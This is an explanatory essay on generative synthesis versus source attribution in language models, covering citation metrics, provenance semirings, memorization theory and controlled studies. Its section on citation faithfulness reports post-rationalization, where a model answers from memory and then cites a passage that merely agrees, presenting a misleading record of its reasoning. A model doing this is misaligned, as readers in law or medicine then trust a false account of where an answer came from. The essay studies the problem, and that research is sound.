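# Is There a Trade-off Between Generative Synthesis and Faithful Source Attribution?

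## What synthesis, citation and provenance mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of earlier writing. Many people now ask these models questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Instead of returning a list of pages for the reader to combine, a language model combines the information itself. Synthesis means producing text that rewords, selects, combines or draws conclusions from several sources.

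A citation is a marker on a statement that points to a source. Provenance is the fuller record of which sources a statement came from and how the writer, human or machine, put them together. A statement can carry a citation and still have poor provenance, for instance when the marker points to only one of the three pages the statement depends on. The concern is that readers lose provenance when a writer synthesizes sources.

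Researchers use these terms somewhat inconsistently. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on machine-written text that comes with evidence. About three quarters of the papers referred to citing, 62% to attributing and 13% to quoting, with overlaps. "Attribution" causes the most confusion because it covers two relationships between a source and a statement that can occur separately. One research community uses it for finding a source that supports a statement, and another uses it for finding the training text that led a model to produce the statement, as Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*.

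### Two films and four quotes

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, give an example small enough to follow word by word. The question is whether two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and the 2006 film *Joy Division*, have directors from the same country. It belongs to a type that *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) builds by joining two relations, here a film's director and that person's country of citizenship. The model, GPT-4, had four quotes to work from:

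| Quote | Subject | Content in brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* | Argentine film of 1974, director Enrique Dawi |
| 2 | Enrique Dawi (1927–1988) | Argentine film director and screenplay writer |
| 3 | *Joy Division* | British-German-Hungarian film of 2006, director Reg Traviss |
| 4 | Reg Traviss (born 1977) | British film director and writer |

Its one-sentence synthesized answer was no, because the Argentine Enrique Dawi directed one film and the British filmmaker Reg Traviss directed the other. Markers at the end of the sentence pointed to quotes 1, 3 and 4.

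None of the quotes contains the answer "no". Reaching it requires identifying each film's director, finding each director's country, and comparing the countries. That synthesis is useful, and the answer is right, but the markers omit quote 2, which is the only one that, as quoted, gives Dawi's nationality. Quote 1 describes the film as Argentine, but a film's country can differ from its director's (*Joy Division* is listed under three countries, and its director has one). A reader who follows all three markers will therefore not find Dawi's nationality in the quoted text, although half the answer depends on it. However, Worledge and colleagues read each quote in the context of its original page, and the page behind quote 1 may well mention where Dawi came from.

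An answer is extractive when it consists of the sources' own words, and abstractive when it rewords, condenses or draws inferences from them. Search results are at the extractive end of this range. Worledge and colleagues define several points between the two ends using entailment. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must accept the claim. Here, *Q* stands for the cited quotes and *u* for a sentence of the answer.

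- A quoted answer strings the sources' own words together, with quotation marks and a little connecting text.
- In a paraphrased answer, *Q* and *u* entail each other (*Q* ⇔ *u*), so the rewording neither adds nor removes information.
- In an entailed answer, *Q* entails *u* (*Q* ⇒ *u*). The sentence may leave things out and draw conclusions, but it adds no new claims.
- In a fully abstractive answer, *u* may also contain claims that *Q* does not entail.

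The film question has quoted, paraphrased and entailed versions. The quoted version pairs each of the four quotes with its marker and leaves the conclusion to the reader. The paraphrased version keeps all four markers, but it credits Dawi with contributions to Argentine cinema and Traviss with work in the British film industry, and no longer gives either man's nationality, which is what the question asked for. It therefore fails the definition of a paraphrase given above. The one-sentence answer is meant to be the entailed version, but on a strict reading of the quotes as printed, it also fails its definition because it depends on one premise they don't state.

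### Documents in the context and documents in the weights

The information in a model's answer can come from its context or its weights. The context is all the text the model can read while it writes: the question, any instructions, and any documents added by a person or a search tool. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) called the weights parametric memory and the external store of documents non-parametric memory, and these terms are still used.

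Their paper also introduced the field's standard design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For each question, a retriever picks the few chunks that match it best, and the generator writes an answer from the question and those chunks. Grounded generation is the general term for writing from documents in the context. A deep research agent extends this idea by searching the web over many steps and writing a long report with citations.

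Anyone who runs such a system can list the documents that were in the context. For the film question, there were four. The operator can print them, delete one and run the model again. The list contains every document that could have shaped the answer through the context, but it does not show which of them did.

The weights allow no such list because they can hold too little of the training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The models' capacity levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers in the weights, and a bit is one yes-or-no's worth of information). Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens, the word-pieces in which models read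 text. At 3.6 bits each, those parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens or so, which is about a page of print. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the plausible range at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which leads to the same conclusion.

This is an average, and also an extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. But the arithmetic fits what happens to ordinary text in training. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize particular passages until their capacity fills up, then memorize less and learn reusable patterns instead. They predict that for most modern models, one cannot reliably tell from the model whether an average document was in the training data. Training documents dissolve in the sense that their effect remains, but it is spread over the same numbers as the effect of every other document,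 and no part of it is labeled.

Most companies do not publish their training data, which makes it harder to trace an answer to that data, but openness alone does not solve the problem. The makers of the open model OLMo can list all 3.2 billion documents that went into it. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present a tool that searches all of them within seconds for word-for-word matches with an answer. They warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer or as support for it. Conversely, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that a generated passage may combine facts, style and structure in a way that corresponds to no single training example.

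A single sentence can draw on both the model's weights and the retrieved documents. Lewis and colleagues had their system write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway and measured how strongly each retrieved document influenced each word. One document dominated as the system began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another as it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word of each title, the influence of the documents evened out. The weights already held the rest of the title, and the same generator could complete *The Sun Also Rises* from its opening words without any documents. A citation marker at the end of the sentence can't show that a document prompted the mention of a book while most of the book's title came from training.

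### Whether a source supports a statement

Corroborative attribution means pointing to a source that supports a statement, whether or not the model used that source. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) supplied the test that most later work relies on. A statement *s* is attributable to a source passage *P* if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

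Their main example is the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date, November 1968. The paragraph does not give his age, but the statement passes because a listener can do the subtraction. In another example, the source gives the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the listener must already know that these three films make up the trilogy, and Rashkin and colleagues list it among the hard cases. The test therefore allows synthesis, but it is vague about how much background knowledge the listener may use. It also does not assess whether *P* is true, which Rashkin and colleagues treat as a separate matter.

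Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned the test into two scores. Citation coverage, which they and many others call citation recall, is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the text they are attached to. Citing many sources after every sentence, including irrelevant ones, can therefore raise coverage while lowering precision.

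Precision gets awkward as soon as a sentence draws on several sources, because each source then supports only part of it. Liu, Zhang and Liang take a sentence on the health benefits of cycling, where one page covers the heart and another covers cholesterol. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but they see no reason to punish a system for bringing the two together. So their formula is

precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

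where *N* is the number of citations and *F* the number that fully support their statement alone. *P* counts the partial supporters, but only where the citations jointly support the whole statement and none of them does so alone. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated a similar pair of scores, with a second model that judges entailment in place of human readers. The 2024 paper by Worledge and colleagues is more lenient and counts a citation as precise if it supports at least one claim in the sentence.

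The film answer shows how much this choice affects precision. Under a strict reading, quotes 1, 3 and 4 together do not support the sentence because they omit Dawi's nationality, so coverage is zero out of one. Precision is three out of three under the lenient rule, because each quote supports part of the sentence. It is zero out of three under Liu, Zhang and Liang's rule, which gives no credit for partial support when the quotes together don't support the whole sentence. Restoring quote 2 makes every score perfect under either rule. Precision figures from different papers can't be compared without checking how each paper defines precision.

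Corroboration is a relation between two texts, independent of the model. Worledge, Shen and colleagues observe that if a different model had written the same sentence, the same sources would still support it. This makes corroboration comparatively easy to check from outside the model, but even a perfect corroboration score does not show where the sentence came from.

### Whether a source caused a statement

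Contributive attribution means pointing to a source that helped cause the model to produce the statement. Worledge, Shen and colleagues define it formally for training documents, by comparing the model with the same model trained on everything except the source in question. Training data attribution methods score training documents in this way; *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the task as estimating how removing or reweighting a training example would change a model's output. The leave-one-out effect is the change from removing one source and redoing everything else.

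One still has to decide what counts as a change. Most methods use the model's loss, which measures how improbable the model finds a given text. Worledge, Shen and colleagues propose comparing the meaning of the answers instead. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model without source *s* gives "at least 3,000 kilometers", then *s* contributed, because the new answer no longer supports the original one. If it gives 3,475,000 meters, *s* did not contribute, even if the loss changed a lot.

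For documents in the context no retraining is necessary, since the operator can delete a document and run the model again. The causal question therefore applies to ordinary citations as well, and Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, built a definition around it. A citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if three conditions hold:

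1. the document was among those in the model's context;
2. the document supports the statement;
3. the document had a causal effect on the statement.

The second condition alone is citation correctness, which is what precision and coverage measure. Citation faithfulness needs all three.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and answers Berlin. Document 1 in its context states this outright, while document 2 mentions only that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model took the answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model took the answer from its weights, which surely contain it, and then chose document 1 because it agrees, the citation is still correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization, which means answering from memory or by other means and then citing a passage that seems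 to fit. A sloppier post-rationalization would cite document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin", and a reader would catch that at once. But a reader can't detect the post-rationalized citation of document 1 from the output, because the answer and citation marker are identical to those in the faithful case.

A post-hoc citation is one that the system finds and attaches after it has written the answer. In one setup that Gao and colleagues tested, the model answers without any documents, and a search tool then attaches the best-matching passage to each statement. Wallat and colleagues class post-hoc citations as unfaithful by design. Such citations may support the answer well, but they cannot record what produced it. Citations that a model writes along with the text are not guaranteed to be faithful either, and Wallat and colleagues found signs of post-rationalization in a model built for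 cited answers. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), which uses the same definition, reports that all but the smallest of the models it tested attach citations to claims from memory about as readily as to claims from the passages.

The third condition is hard to test. If both the weights and document 1 contain the answer, deleting document 1 will probably leave "Berlin" in place, even if the document contributed to the original answer. According to Wallat and colleagues, when someone alters the relevant passage, a faithful model should either change its statement or reach the same statement by another route, such as memory. This is sensible, but it means that an unchanged answer is weak evidence either way unless one can also see how the model reached it. Abbas and colleagues avoid the problem by editing the passages to contain a false value and checking whether the model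 reports that value or the original.

Whether a cited document influenced the model's answer seems not to matter to the reader when a short passage settles the fact. Someone who wants to know the capital of Germany can open document 1, find it there and stop. The influence matters more when the source is long or technical and the reader cannot easily judge whether it supports the claim, as in law and medicine, the cases that Wallat and colleagues have in mind. There the citation also serves as a report of how the model reached its answer, and people trust the answer on that basis. Anyone who wants to pay authors for their influence on a model, or to find the training text behind a recurring error, needs to know what caused the output.

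In the film answer, quote 2 may have contributed to the sentence without getting a marker, which would be the reverse of a post-rationalized citation. GPT-4 wrote the sentence by condensing the quoted version, which included quote 2, and a separate prompt then chose the markers. "Argentine" could have come from quote 2, from a loose reading of quote 1, or from the model's weights, and the markers don't show which.

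### Three claims about the trade-off

People who say that synthesis and attribution pull against each other may mean any of three things.

The strongest claim is that synthesis necessarily destroys provenance, because blending sources means losing track of them. *The Extractive-Abstractive Axis* (Teneva, 2023) comes close to this claim. It describes the output of generative models as highly abstractive "by design" and links that to problems of licensing and attribution, but it doesn't call the loss of provenance unavoidable. A single real synthesis with a complete record of its sources would disprove the claim. For corroboration, the film answer with quote 2 restored may be such a case. For causes, especially causes in the weights, it is much less obvious what a counterexample would look like.

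A weaker claim is that current systems lose provenance in practice, whatever might be possible in principle. This claim has to be tested by measurement, and the results can go out of date. When Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four generative search engines in early 2023, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures explain why the claim took hold, but they don't show how systems perform now, because the audited products are several generations old.

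The third claim is that synthesis preserves provenance but makes it take longer to check. Its main basis is a 2024 experiment by Worledge and colleagues, which measured the time a person needs to decide whether a sentence's citations support everything in it. This time to verify rose as answers became more abstractive, and that could hold even for a system that never miscites. To check the quoted version of the film answer, a reader only has to match the words against their source and make sure they aren't taken out of context. To check the one-sentence version, the reader has to open three quotes, work out which part of the sentence each one supports, and notice that a fourth is missing.

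## Must combining sources destroy provenance? Arguments from theory

Even without running a language model, we can use theory to find a counterexample to the claim that synthesis necessarily destroys provenance. But people believe the claim for several different reasons, and a counterexample to one may not refute the others.

### A conclusion that no source states

A synthesized statement often appears in none of its sources. The film answer casts doubt on the argument that there is therefore no page to cite. Database researchers have a more exact reply, because databases synthesize all the time. A query (a request to a database) matches rows from different tables, merges the results and computes totals, so the rows of its answer may exist nowhere in the stored data.

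In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) gave every input row a label and worked out how a query should combine the labels. Labels multiply when the query joins two rows, and add when the same result can arise in two ways. Each result ends up with a polynomial that shows which sources were used together and which were alternatives. A semiring is any set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow the usual school rules, but it need not have subtraction.

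The answer needs all four film quotes, *q*₁ to *q*₄, so its provenance is *q*₁·*q*₂·*q*₃·*q*₄. If the page that *q*₁ comes from also gives the first director's nationality, in a passage *h*, then either *h* or *q*₂ can supply that premise, and the expression becomes *q*₁·(*q*₂ + *h*)·*q*₃·*q*₄. A reader can see from this that the answer is still supported without *q*₂ but not without *q*₄.

A list of sources records less than a polynomial does. In an example from Green and colleagues' paper, two results of the same query have the polynomials 2*s*² + *rs* and 2*r*² + *rs*, but the list of contributing rows is {*r*, *s*} for both. If row *s* turns out to be wrong and someone sets *s* = 0, the first result disappears, while the second remains as 2*r*². The polynomial also makes it unnecessary to rerun the query. If the table holds five copies of row *r* and one of row *s*, substituting those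 numbers into 2*r*² + *rs* gives 55, the number of copies of the second result that the query would return.

Polynomials of this kind fail for totals and averages, as Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, proved. Take three salaries of 20, 10 and 15. The total is 45, but it becomes 30 if the third row turns out to be an error. Sums and products of labels can express "this result holds if these rows are present". They can't express "30 is right only if row 3 is absent". Listing a separate total for every possible set of rows would take 7 entries for three salaries and over a billion for thirty. The solution is to attach the labels to the numbers inside the total:

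*p*₁⊗20 + *p*₂⊗10 + *p*₃⊗15

Here *p*₁⊗20 means roughly "20, if row 1 is present". Deleting row 3 means setting *p*₃ to 0, which leaves 30. The expression has one term for each input salary.

An average is one sum divided by another, so the same device covers the way researchers pool the results of several studies. Suppose three studies find effects of 2, 4 and 6, and an analyst gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The pooled effect is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.4, a number that no study reports. Its provenance is

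(*p*₁⊗1.0 + *p*₂⊗1.2 + *p*₃⊗1.2) / (*p*₁⊗0.5 + *p*₂⊗0.3 + *p*₃⊗0.2)

Setting a label to 0 removes that study from both sums, which rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.

| Study removed | Calculation | Pooled effect | Change from 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.4 / 0.5 | 4.80 | +1.40 |
| 2 | 2.2 / 0.7 | 3.14 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 2.2 / 0.8 | 2.75 | −0.65 |

The provenance of 3.4 is complete. It contains every input, its weight, and what would happen without it.

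The last column gives each study's leave-one-out effect, which is a poor substitute for the full expression. Studies 2 and 3 each add 1.2 to the upper sum, yet removing study 3 moves the result two and a half times as far as removing study 2, because study 2 lies close to the average. A study that found exactly the average, 3.4, would have a leave-one-out effect of zero whatever its weight. Looking for the smallest set of sources that reproduces the answer has a similar weakness. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, note that the number 3 alone would "explain" the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

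So combining sources does not have to destroy provenance, because a conclusion that no source states can still have a full record of its sources. But the algebra in this counterexample works because joins, sums and averages follow exact rules, and someone knows which rule produced the result. No such formula produces a sentence like "the literature has grown more cautious." A careful writer can list the passages that led to it, but no theorem guarantees that the list is complete.

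### Stable learners and rare facts

Another argument concerns training data. A good model performs well on text it has never seen, and supposedly it can do this only if it doesn't depend much on any one training document. If every document contributes almost nothing to an answer, no document is worth citing.

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, gave this intuition a precise form. Write *A*(*S*) for the model that an algorithm learns from the training set *S*, and *S*∖*i* for the same set without example *i*. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

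|loss of *A*(*S*) on *z* − loss of *A*(*S*∖*i*) on *z*| ≤ β

for every training set *S*, every example *i* and every test case *z*. This puts a ceiling on all leave-one-out effects at once. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable when β shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples. They prove that the error of a stable algorithm on its training data is then a good guide to its error on new data, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√*m*. Some well-known methods meet the condition because they penalize complicated solutions. For one of these, under simple assumptions, β is at most 1/(2λ*m*), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.01 and a million examples, no single example can change the loss on any test case by more than 0.00005.

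The proof shows that stable algorithms perform well on new data, but the argument against provenance relies on the converse, that algorithms which perform well on new data are stable. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that algorithms which simply minimize their training error are not stable in this sense. Their paper also covers the *k*-nearest-neighbor rule, which generalizes without uniform stability. It classifies a new case by a majority vote among the *k* most similar training examples. Removing a random example from a training set of *m* examples changes a given prediction with probability at most *k*/*m*, which is five in a million for *k* = 5 and a million examples. By that measure the rule hardly depends on any single example, yet every prediction comes from five known examples that anyone can list.

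Even where uniform stability holds, each source's contribution is small but can still be recorded. In an average of a million numbers, each number has a tiny effect, yet the provenance expression includes a term for it. The real difficulty is that nobody can use a citation to a million sources.

Small contributions can also differ a lot in size. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied models with fewer parameters than training examples. They found that leaving out one training example has an effect of order *b*²/*n* when the test case is that same example, and at most about *b*/*n* when the test case is unrelated. Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *b* measures the size of the true parameters, which they expect to be far above 1 in large models. With *b* = 100 and a million examples, and ignoring constants, the effects are 0.01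 and 0.0001. The first is a hundred times the second, which is enough for a tracing method to tell them apart.

For rare facts, learning theory suggests the opposite. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) starts from the observation that natural data has a long tail, with a great many kinds of thing appearing only once or twice in a dataset. For example, a collection of *n* labeled bird photographs might contain exactly one picture of some species taken from below. That picture may be an outlier that will never recur, in which case learning its label gains nothing. Or it may belong to a kind that makes up about one in *n* of all bird photographs, in which case more will appear, and a learner that ignored the first will probably mislabel them. The learner can't tell which case it is from one picture. Kinds that do recur are common enough in total that ignoring them all would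 noticeably reduce accuracy, so the best learner has to memorize the labels in both cases.

Feldman defines memorization of a training example as the probability that the trained model gives the example its recorded label, minus the probability that a model trained without the example would do so. In his numerical case, 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds, and the *i*-th most common kind occurs in proportion to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and a learner that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. An accurate learner therefore can't be uniformly stable on data like this, and it depends most on single examples for rare facts, for which a reader has few other sources.

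It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. Feldman's theorem concerns labels in classification. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes supporting evidence from later image and language experiments but considers it unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets. Another survey, *SoK* (2023), adds that memorizing an example need not affect any prediction except the one for that example. For instance, a model may memorize a mislabeled photograph without changing its predictions for other photographs.

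Traces of this kind can survive when a model combines what it has memorized. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) describes a linear model in which some features occur in exactly one training example. The trained model still predicts well on combinations of such features that it never saw together. These predictions are easy to trace because the model gives zero weight to any feature that no training example contains, so deleting the one example with a given rare feature removes that feature's contribution to the prediction.

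Zhou and colleagues saw similar behavior in small image networks trained to add the values of three handwritten characters. Some characters belonged to classes with only one training example. Networks that processed each character separately and had memorized their training data could handle inputs with two of these rare characters. Networks that lacked either property did significantly worse. In these toy cases, synthesis works because the model has memorized single examples.

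*On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) studies whether accurate models must, as a general law, retain traces of their data. For a family of idealized learning problems, the researchers count how many training examples an observer could recognize as such, given only the finished model. In much of this family they find a sharp accuracy threshold. To exceed it on the hardest problems, any learner that uses its data efficiently must leave a constant fraction of its examples identifiable. Below the threshold, some algorithms leave none identifiable, because they limit how much the model can depend on any one example.

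However, Voitovych and colleagues also show that the same split does not occur in a standard theory of classification, where the identifiable examples can be a tiny fraction of the whole. Showing that a document was in the training set also doesn't establish that it led to a particular sentence. I expect that in a large model, common knowledge is spread over countless documents and some rare facts are tied to one or two, but these theorems don't determine the proportion of each.

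### When either of two sources would have been enough

Suppose sources A and B both state a fact, and the model would have given the same answer with either one alone. Both leave-one-out effects are then zero, although removing both sources would make the answer disappear. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the salary database, for example, department 2 has two employees, so its entry in the list of departments has the provenance *r*₁ + *r*₂. Deleting one employee leaves the department on the list, but deleting both removes it.

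The zeros come from the choice of measure, so they don't show that neither source contributed. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives a different result. It measures how much each source adds when the sources are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Whichever of A and B comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each source gets one half.

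| Situation | Provenance | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either source is enough | *a* + *b* | 0 | ½ |
| The answer needs both | *a*·*b* | 1 | ½ |

The Shapley value divides the credit sensibly but is the same in both rows, so a reader who learns that source B has a serious error can't use it to work out whether the answer still stands. The reader can work that out from the provenance expression, which also determines both of the other columns. Mixed cases work the same way. If A states a finding outright, while B and C support it only when combined, the provenance is *a* + *b*·*c*, all three leave-one-out effects are zero, and the Shapley values are ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙.

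Computing Shapley values exactly requires testing every subset of the sources, which takes 16 runs for four documents and about a million for twenty. Tong and colleagues list the Shapley value among the quantities that often require too much computation for modern models. Each source's share also shrinks when other sources contain the same information. If a thousand pages name the capital of Germany and any one would be enough, each gets a thousandth of the credit, which is fair but not useful as a citation.

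Scoring sources as a group avoids part of the problem. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out that many tracing methods score each training example separately and add up the scores, which ignores interactions between examples and counts near-duplicates several times. They instead score a whole group by how much more uncertain the model's prediction becomes when training excludes that group. Finding the best group exactly is infeasible in general, so they approximate it.

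Lin and colleagues face the same redundancy within a single file of police records, where an officer's name may appear in an internal affairs report, a court hearing report and an incident summary. Their method can return several passages, each of which is enough to reproduce the answer. These correspond to the terms of a sum like *a* + *b*. No single citation is uniquely correct in such cases, but a list of the alternatives is still a good record of where the answer came from.

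### Recording sources and recovering them

The last argument concerns the inside of the model, where text from every source passes through the same machinery. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then mixes these vectors layer by layer. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, asked how reliably anyone could look at such a vector and tell which of two origins it had. Let *P* and *Q* be the distributions of vectors from the two origins. If both origins are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is

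½ (1 − TV(*P*, *Q*))

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a distance of 0, the best method is no better than a coin toss, and at 0.9 it is wrong 5% of the time. Perfect recovery is possible only if the distributions don't overlap.

The formula is a standard result in statistics, so the argument depends on whether the distributions overlap. They certainly overlap at the model's input, because the word "the" gets the same vector whichever document it came from. Deeper in the model, the vectors also carry information about the surrounding words, and Pant and colleagues assume an overlap there without proving it. If that overlap is slight in practice, the error rate will be low. Pant and colleagues also exclude models that keep the two kinds of text apart by design.

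Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem limits only what someone can recover from the vectors alone. The same is true of the pooled studies. Nobody can work out the three effects from the result 3.4 and the three weights, because effects of 3, 3.5 and 4.25 would also give 3.4, but the analyst still has the original effects in a spreadsheet. Similarly, a system can record which document each word came from before the text enters the model, and later mixing does not change that record.

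Recording provenance means writing it down during synthesis, and recovering it means inferring it afterwards from the result. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for checking answers about scholarly papers, cites a survey by Pang and colleagues that similarly distinguishes methods that embed explicit markers beforehand from methods that infer provenance from a model's behavior.

Recovering provenance after the fact can be expensive and unreliable. Lin and colleagues explain that a database can track provenance while it evaluates a query, but a language model's provenance has to be reverse-engineered from its answer. When three models, all now several generations old, were asked which sentences they had used, the sentences they named were enough to reproduce the original answer in only 53% to 74% of cases. Deleting one sentence at a time and asking again is more dependable, but on documents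 averaging 9,000 tokens it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. Their own method costs about as much as the original question, but it finds a passage that would have been enough to produce the answer, which may differ from the passage the model relied on the first time.

It is also hard to decide what to record. A list of the documents in the context is too coarse. Logging every calculation inside the model would record too much, because a standard model computes each new vector as a weighted sum over all the earlier positions in the text, and the weights are practically never zero. The provenance of any word would then include every word before it. That record would be complete, but it wouldn't help the reader tell which sources mattered.

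A record is useful only if each step of the synthesis draws on just a few sources, as in the pooled calculation. *PAGR* (2026) applies provenance semirings to retrieval for language models and describes a system by Gann and Gertz that works this way. The system turns retrieved passages into small programs in the logic language Prolog. Running these programs leaves a trace that links each reasoning step to its source.

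Someone has to set up such a record before the model writes its answer. It is too late to do this for knowledge already in the weights, even if the developer kept a list of every training document. Anyone who wants to know how one of those documents affected an answer has to estimate it afterwards.

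## Controlled comparisons of rewriting freedom and citation format

In theory, a system could synthesize freely and still cite completely. Measuring how close real systems come takes controlled experiments. Comparing finished products won't settle it, because they differ in model, search tool, answer length and page design. The more useful experiments hold most of these fixed and vary one choice, such as how far the text may depart from its sources' wording or how large a passage each citation covers.

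### Faithfulness that comes from copying

Summarization researchers met this problem before ChatGPT came out. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) points out that a summarizer can make fewer false statements simply by copying more of the article. A reported improvement in faithfulness may therefore come from more copying.

To separate the two, they measured how faithful the same model is at different levels of copying. They sorted training examples into four groups by the share of each summary's words that also appear in the article, and trained one copy of the model on each group. Three raters then judged whether each summary was faithful to its article, for 200 articles. One of the tasks was to write a headline from the first sentence of a news story:

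| Training examples | Words that also appear in the source | "Faithful" judgments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most abstractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

On the other task, summarizing how-to articles, faithfulness also rose with copying, probably from 81% to 90%. (The paper's first table for that task seems to have its two columns swapped, since the baseline's two figures appear in the opposite order in the next table.)

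These four points form a curve, and a real improvement has to land above it. The ordinary headline model, trained on all the examples, was 83.3% faithful and took 76.1% of its words from the source. An earlier method for improving faithfulness, which drops the training examples that the model fits worst, raised faithfulness to 87.2% but also raised copying to 79.6%. At that level of copying, a straight line between the table's last two rows gives about 87.8% faithfulness, so the method moved along the curve without rising above it.

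Ladhak and colleagues then showed that a system can be more faithful than the curve predicts for its level of copying. They had all four models write a headline and trained a selector to pick the most abstractive one that it judged faithful. The selected headlines took 64.6% of their words from the source and were 84.2% faithful, compared with about 82% on the curve at that level of copying. When they used the raters' judgments instead of the selector, faithfulness reached 98% at a similar level of copying. That figure is inflated because the same judgments were used to both choose and score the headlines. Still, it suggests that for most articles at least one model had written a faithful and fairly abstractive headline, and that the hard part was identifying it.

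Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their 2023 audit of four generative search engines, in which 34 raters assessed the engines' answers to 1,450 queries. The last column shows how closely each engine's sentences matched the wording of the pages they cited, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Engine | Citation coverage | Citation precision | Perceived utility (out of 5) | Overlap with cited text |
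| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Precision fell as perceived utility rose, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues put this down to copying. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its citations were accurate but its answer was useless. Coverage was also lower where there was less to copy, averaging 63.4% on search queries with a short answer in Wikipedia and 44.3% on essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford.

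A correlation across four products is weak evidence, though. The utility ratings span less than a third of a point, and the engines differed in many ways besides how much they copied.

### One set of quotes, written up in different ways

Worledge and colleagues fixed the evidence for each question and changed how freely GPT-4 could write it up, which an audit of products can't do. Four of their five operating points are the quoted, paraphrased, entailed and abstractive answers defined earlier. The fifth is a plain list of source passages, like a page of search results. In the table, *u* is a sentence of the answer and *Q* is the set of quotes it cites.

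| Operating point | Condition | How they produced it | Average words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extractive | *u* is itself a source passage | List of passages of about 1,000 characters | 236 |
| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and *u* contains every quote word for word | GPT-4 answers in quotes from the passages | 57 |
| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u* | GPT-4 rewrites the quoted answer | 60 |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | GPT-4 makes the quoted answer more concise | 33 |
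| Abstractive | *Q* entails the cited claims in *u*, and *u* may contain others | GPT-4 improves the quoted answer by adding information | 38 |

For the last three rows, GPT-4 received the question and the quoted answer but not the source passages, so all three versions started from the same quotes. Citations were then chosen from those quotes using a separate prompt.

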